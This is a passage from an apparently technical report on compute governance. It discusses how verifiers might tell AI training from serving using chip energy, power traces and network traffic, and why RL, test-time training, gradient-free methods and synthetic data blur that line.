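That assumption looks doubtful. In *INT v.s. FP*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 3 billion weights using 8-bit integers and lost almost no accuracy. Those models are small, and current chips mostly support floating-point versions of such formats. But floating-point training in 8 and 4 bits already works on very large models.

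The bound could therefore be weaker on newer chips. On a GB200, 4-bit work is four times as fast as 16-bit work, so the capacity cap on a half-used chip would be 2 instead of 1. Changing only the speed and keeping the A100's energy figures would raise the worst case from 1.16 to about 1.56. Hidden 4-bit operations would probably also take less energy, which would raise the worst case further, but no one has published the measurements needed to calculate the bound for these chips.

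### Why the shape of power tells more than the total

These results are consistent with the experiments in which classifiers identified training from power or current almost every time, because those classifiers used the shape of the signal over time, while the bound uses only total energy. A few operations that each use a lot of energy can consume the same total as many operations that each use little, so a verifier can't tell the two apart from the total alone. The rhythm of training steps comes from the order in which the work happens, so a verifier can detect it without knowing how much energy an operation takes.

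The shape of the power trace adds little to an estimate of the amount of computation if the energy per operation can vary freely from moment to moment. Kimpson and colleagues point out that real chips can change their power and clock speed only so fast. A verifier that modeled those limits could probably get a tighter bound from the full trace than from total energy alone, but they leave that modeling to later work.

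A clear rhythm would at least let the verifier count the steps of a training run. The verifier could then multiply that count by the operations per step to get the size of the run, but the operations per step depend on the model size and batch size, which the verifier would have to learn from the operator.

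## Workloads that are neither plainly training nor plainly serving

The methods described so far mostly assume that a chip is either training or serving, but several ordinary ways of building models mix the two. Developers use them to improve the model or save money, not to hide anything. They still make verification harder, because a model can become more capable while most of the chips involved appear to be serving.

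### Reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns from a fixed collection of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it learns from text it writes. The model attempts a batch of tasks, such as math problems, usually several times each. A program or another model scores the attempts, called rollouts, and a training step makes the better ones more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch of rollouts.

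In reinforcement learning, generating rollouts usually takes most of the time. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that one task spent 71 percent of its time on generation, 7 percent on scoring and 22 percent on training. Longer responses raise generation's share. *SortedRL* (2026) puts generation at 70 percent of computing resources when responses can reach 16,000 tokens, and *History Rhymes* (2025) found that generation took over 95 percent of the time at 32,000 tokens or more. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) measured only 49 to 58 percent, which it attributes to shorter responses.

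Generation accounts for a much smaller share of an RL run's operations than of its time, because decode uses the chip's arithmetic units inefficiently. If the developer trains once on every generated token, generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations (2N per token, against 6N for training). Epoch AI, a research group, assumes that RL uses 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. A verifier who converted chip-hours into operations at the pretraining rate could therefore overestimate the size of an RL run.

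Many developers generate and train on separate chips. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes RL on a model with 106 billion weights, using 128 H200s for training and 352 for generation. The run in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) used 8 chips for training and 16 for generation. The run in *Maco-RL* (2026) used more chips for training (64) than for generation (32 to 40). In these three runs, between about a quarter and two thirds of the chips performed backward passes.

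The other chips run ordinary serving software, but Gholipour and colleagues say that generating rollouts is "not ordinary serving". In the simplest arrangement, training can't begin until the slowest rollout finishes, so some chips sit idle near the end of each batch. Newer systems avoid this pause. The INTELLECT-3 run, for example, kept the load on the generating chips constant by immediately replacing each finished rollout with a new request.

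The clearest difference from ordinary serving is that the generating chips keep receiving new weights. INTELLECT-3 took about 25 minutes per training step, so its generating chips could receive nearly 60 versions of the model in a day. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that sends new weights after every optimizer update, while the chips are still generating responses, so different versions of the model can write parts of the same response. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that also clears the KV cache whenever new weights arrive. Ordinary servers load new weights too, but rarely this often.

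These transfers are large. At 16 bits per weight, a copy of INTELLECT-3 is 212 GB, so sending one to a server every 25 minutes averages about 140 MB/s. Scher and Thiergart estimated only 85 KB/s of incoming text for a much larger group of serving chips. The transfers also follow an unusual pattern, because the same data goes to many servers at regular intervals. No one appears to have tested this pattern as an indicator.

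The generating chips don't have to be near the training chips. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the software company Cursor, says that clusters in the United States and Europe generated text for one run and received new weights at every step. These updates can be much smaller when developers train only a LoRA adapter. For one adapter, *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) reduced each update to 1.3 MB, with a slight loss of accuracy.

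### Learning while serving

Some models update part of their weights as they process a prompt. This is called test-time training, and it is used mainly to handle long documents without storing everything in a growing KV cache. The model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) trains on next-token prediction over the text it is given, compressing that text into its weights. With 128,000 tokens of context, it ran 2.7 times as fast on an H100 as a model with full attention.

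Other versions of test-time training change less of the model or simplify the update. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) updates one matrix in each of the model's standard processing blocks and can be added to existing models. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) calculates the update directly from stored activations before decoding begins, so serving needs no ordinary backward pass.

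Updating every weight takes much more computation. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) estimates that one such update on a context of 100,000 tokens takes as much computation as generating about 120,000 tokens. The methods are also fairly new. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) tested models of up to 1.3 billion weights.

The changed weights usually apply only to the current text, much like a KV cache, so the developer ends up with the same model as before. A monitor that watched for weight writes would still flag them, and some versions also perform a backward pass.

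*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor serves its coding model to users, turns their responses into rewards and uses those rewards to adjust all of the model's weights. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from user interactions. After testing the new version, the company can release it as little as five hours after the previous one. For a separate model that suggests edits as people type, Cursor reports taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step.

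Here the same computation serves a customer and produces training data. The only sign of training on the serving chips is that their weights change several times a day. The backward passes run later, possibly on other chips.

### Training without a backward pass

A developer can also improve a model by trying small changes to its weights and keeping those that help. **Zeroth-order methods** do this with forward passes alone. Li and Ding (2026), in *Inference-Native Zeroth-Order Optimization for LLMs*, give the standard two-sided rule:

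- c = [L(θ + εd) − L(θ − εd)] / 2ε
- θ ← θ − ηcd

Here θ is the set of weights, d is a random direction, ε is the size of the trial change and η sets the size of the update. The model computes its loss L twice on the same text, once with the weights moved slightly in direction d and once with them moved the opposite way. The difference between the two losses determines whether the update moves the weights forward or backward along d, and how far.

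The main attraction of zeroth-order training is that it uses less memory. *FZOO* (Dang, Guo and Zhao, 2025) reports that the backward pass in training with Adam can raise memory use to more than ten times what inference needs. *ZO2* (2025) saves more accelerator memory by keeping the weights in the host computer and sending them to the chip as needed.

Li and Ding made this kind of training almost identical to serving. On a model with 14 billion weights, a complete training step took 92.99 milliseconds, and the same inference without training took 91.93. Their system can keep the original weights frozen and store the changes separately, as LoRA does, so training and customer requests can share a batch. They timed models with up to 32 billion weights, but their full learning comparisons used a model with only 1.3 billion.

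**Evolution strategies** test many slightly different versions of a model and move the weights toward those that score best. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025), the chips exchange only these scores, because each chip can recreate the random changes the others tested. For 8,192 versions of a model with 7 billion weights, the scores would take up about 33 KB at four bytes each, while the model's gradients would take up 14 GB at 16 bits each. The paper's method reached up to 91 percent of the speed of pure batch inference.

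Both approaches work for tuning existing models. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) tuned models with billions of weights by testing only 30 versions at a time. Sarkar and colleagues tuned a model with 14 billion weights on 32 chips for 12 hours, which raised its score on a math competition from 13 to 30 percent. *ESSA* (2025) tuned the largest of these models, with 32 billion weights, by adjusting a small set of added values. That model scored 84.5 percent on a math test with 16-bit weights and 83.4 percent with 4-bit weights.

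Pretraining this way is still far from practical for large models. Sarkar and colleagues pretrained a tiny language model and got a better result than their small conventional baseline, but their largest run needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours. At that ratio, repeating Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 2.6 million H100s for 90 days. The ratio may not hold for large models, since the experiment deliberately used extra computation to learn more from limited data. Tuning can also be slow. Dang and colleagues say earlier zeroth-order methods usually need tens of times more steps than conventional training, although their own method narrows the gap. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that standard evolution strategies often need substantial GPU-hours.

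### Generating text to train another model

Developers often train a model on text generated by a stronger one. Before its RL stage, INTELLECT-3 was trained on six datasets totaling 217 billion tokens. Senghaas and colleagues say the two collections these datasets come from contain reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Generating that text may have taken as much computation as training on it. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, so generating 217 billion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10^22 operations. This is an upper estimate, because R1 didn't write every token in the datasets. INTELLECT-3 uses 12 billion weights per token, and one pass of training on the same text takes almost the same number of operations.

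The chips that ran R1 performed only inference. Even a perfect classifier would have correctly labeled their workload as serving, and that label would not have shown that the text they generated would later train a different model. Other organizations assembled and published the two collections before INTELLECT-3's developers used them.

RL also produces a large amount of text in its rollouts, which developers typically discard after use. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) examines rollouts as a second record of what the model learned, alongside its weights. If another model can learn the same things from them, checking only the movement of weights would miss one way of passing on the results of training.

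### Which indicators each workload shows

| Workload | Backward pass | Optimizer state | Weight writes | Arithmetic intensity | Traffic between chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, training chips | Yes | Yes | Every step | High | Gradients, then new weights sent out |
| RL, generating chips | No | No | New weights loaded often | As in decode | New weights received |
| Test-time training | In some versions | Little or none | Frequent, usually temporary | Mostly as in prefill while reading | As in serving |
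| Learning from customers, serving chips | No | No | New weights every few hours | As in serving | New weights received |
| Zeroth-order methods | No | Optional | Small, can be kept apart from the original weights | As in prefill when scoring text | Little beyond serving |
| Evolution strategies | No | Optional | Once per update | As in batch inference | Scores only |
| Generating training data | No | No | No | Mostly as in decode | As in serving |

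These entries follow from how the methods work, not from tests of detectors. Neither study that measured a chip's current included any of these workloads. A classifier trained to recognize the lull during an optimizer update would have little to detect on most of these chips.

### Whether training and serving will converge

In his April 2026 review of hardware governance, Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary". Workload classification depends on training and inference producing different readings, and he expects that difference to shrink as the two become more alike. In *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari adds that the distinction may also matter less, because models can gain capability from extra computation while answering. In his illustration, a capability that would take 10^26 operations of training might take only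 10^24 if the model computes more for each answer.

The first argument is convincing for individual chips. Generating rollouts is nearly the same work for a chip as serving customers, and some gradient-free training can share a batch with customer requests. The argument is less convincing for a whole RL run, because some of the chips still perform backward passes, exchange gradients, and repeatedly send new weights to the rest. A verifier who could see the network might recognize the run even if most of its chips appeared to be serving.

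Pretraining also remains distinct. Gholipour and colleagues note that most of its computation goes to forward and backward passes over fixed data. Gradient-free methods have not replaced it at scale, so a verifier can still search for large new models built from scratch by looking for gradient traffic and a regular rhythm, with the limits described in earlier sections. These signs become less useful as developers shift computation from pretraining to RL or build on existing models.

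Ansari suggests accounting for all of a chip's computation as one alternative to classifying it. If trusted hardware could show that declared work used all of the chip's capacity, the verifier would know that none was left for other work. This hardware is at an early design stage, and the declaration would still have to state what the work was for.

### How the definition changes the evidence

If a rule defined training as computing gradients, the backward pass would be the important indicator. In INTELLECT-3's RL stage, the rule would cover about 27 percent of the chips but about three quarters of the operations, assuming the developers trained once on every token. It would leave out evolution strategies, which can permanently improve a model, and would include some test-time training even though that may not change the model permanently.

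Defining training as a lasting change to a model's weights fits those cases better. The verifier would use hashes or samples to compare the weights a company serves at different times, regardless of how the company had changed them. The comparison would have to include adapters and other added weights, because Li and Ding's method can leave the original weights untouched. The verifier would also need to confirm that temporary changes were temporary. The definition would still need a threshold, since trivial adjustments also change the weights. The comparison also doesn't show how much computation produced the change.

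Existing laws mostly measure computation, and California's count includes later reinforcement learning. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act also includes synthetic data generation and other work meant to improve a model before deployment. Under that approach, much of the computation that counts looks like serving, and a verifier can't tell from chip readings whether the generated text went to a customer or into a training set. The verifier would need records of who requested the text and what happened to it. *Beyond Training* notes that major AI providers already count tokens for each request, which would help if the company cooperates. But it rates none of the 20 mechanisms it reviews as adequate against a state that runs its own chips.

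A rule could instead limit total computation, whatever its purpose. The verifier would then rely on the number of chips, their hours in use and their energy use, and wouldn't need to classify workloads. The limit would cover RL, gradient-free training and data generation, as well as capability gained from longer answers. It would also restrict ordinary inference for customers, so it suits a facility with an agreed capacity better than a company whose customer demand is growing.
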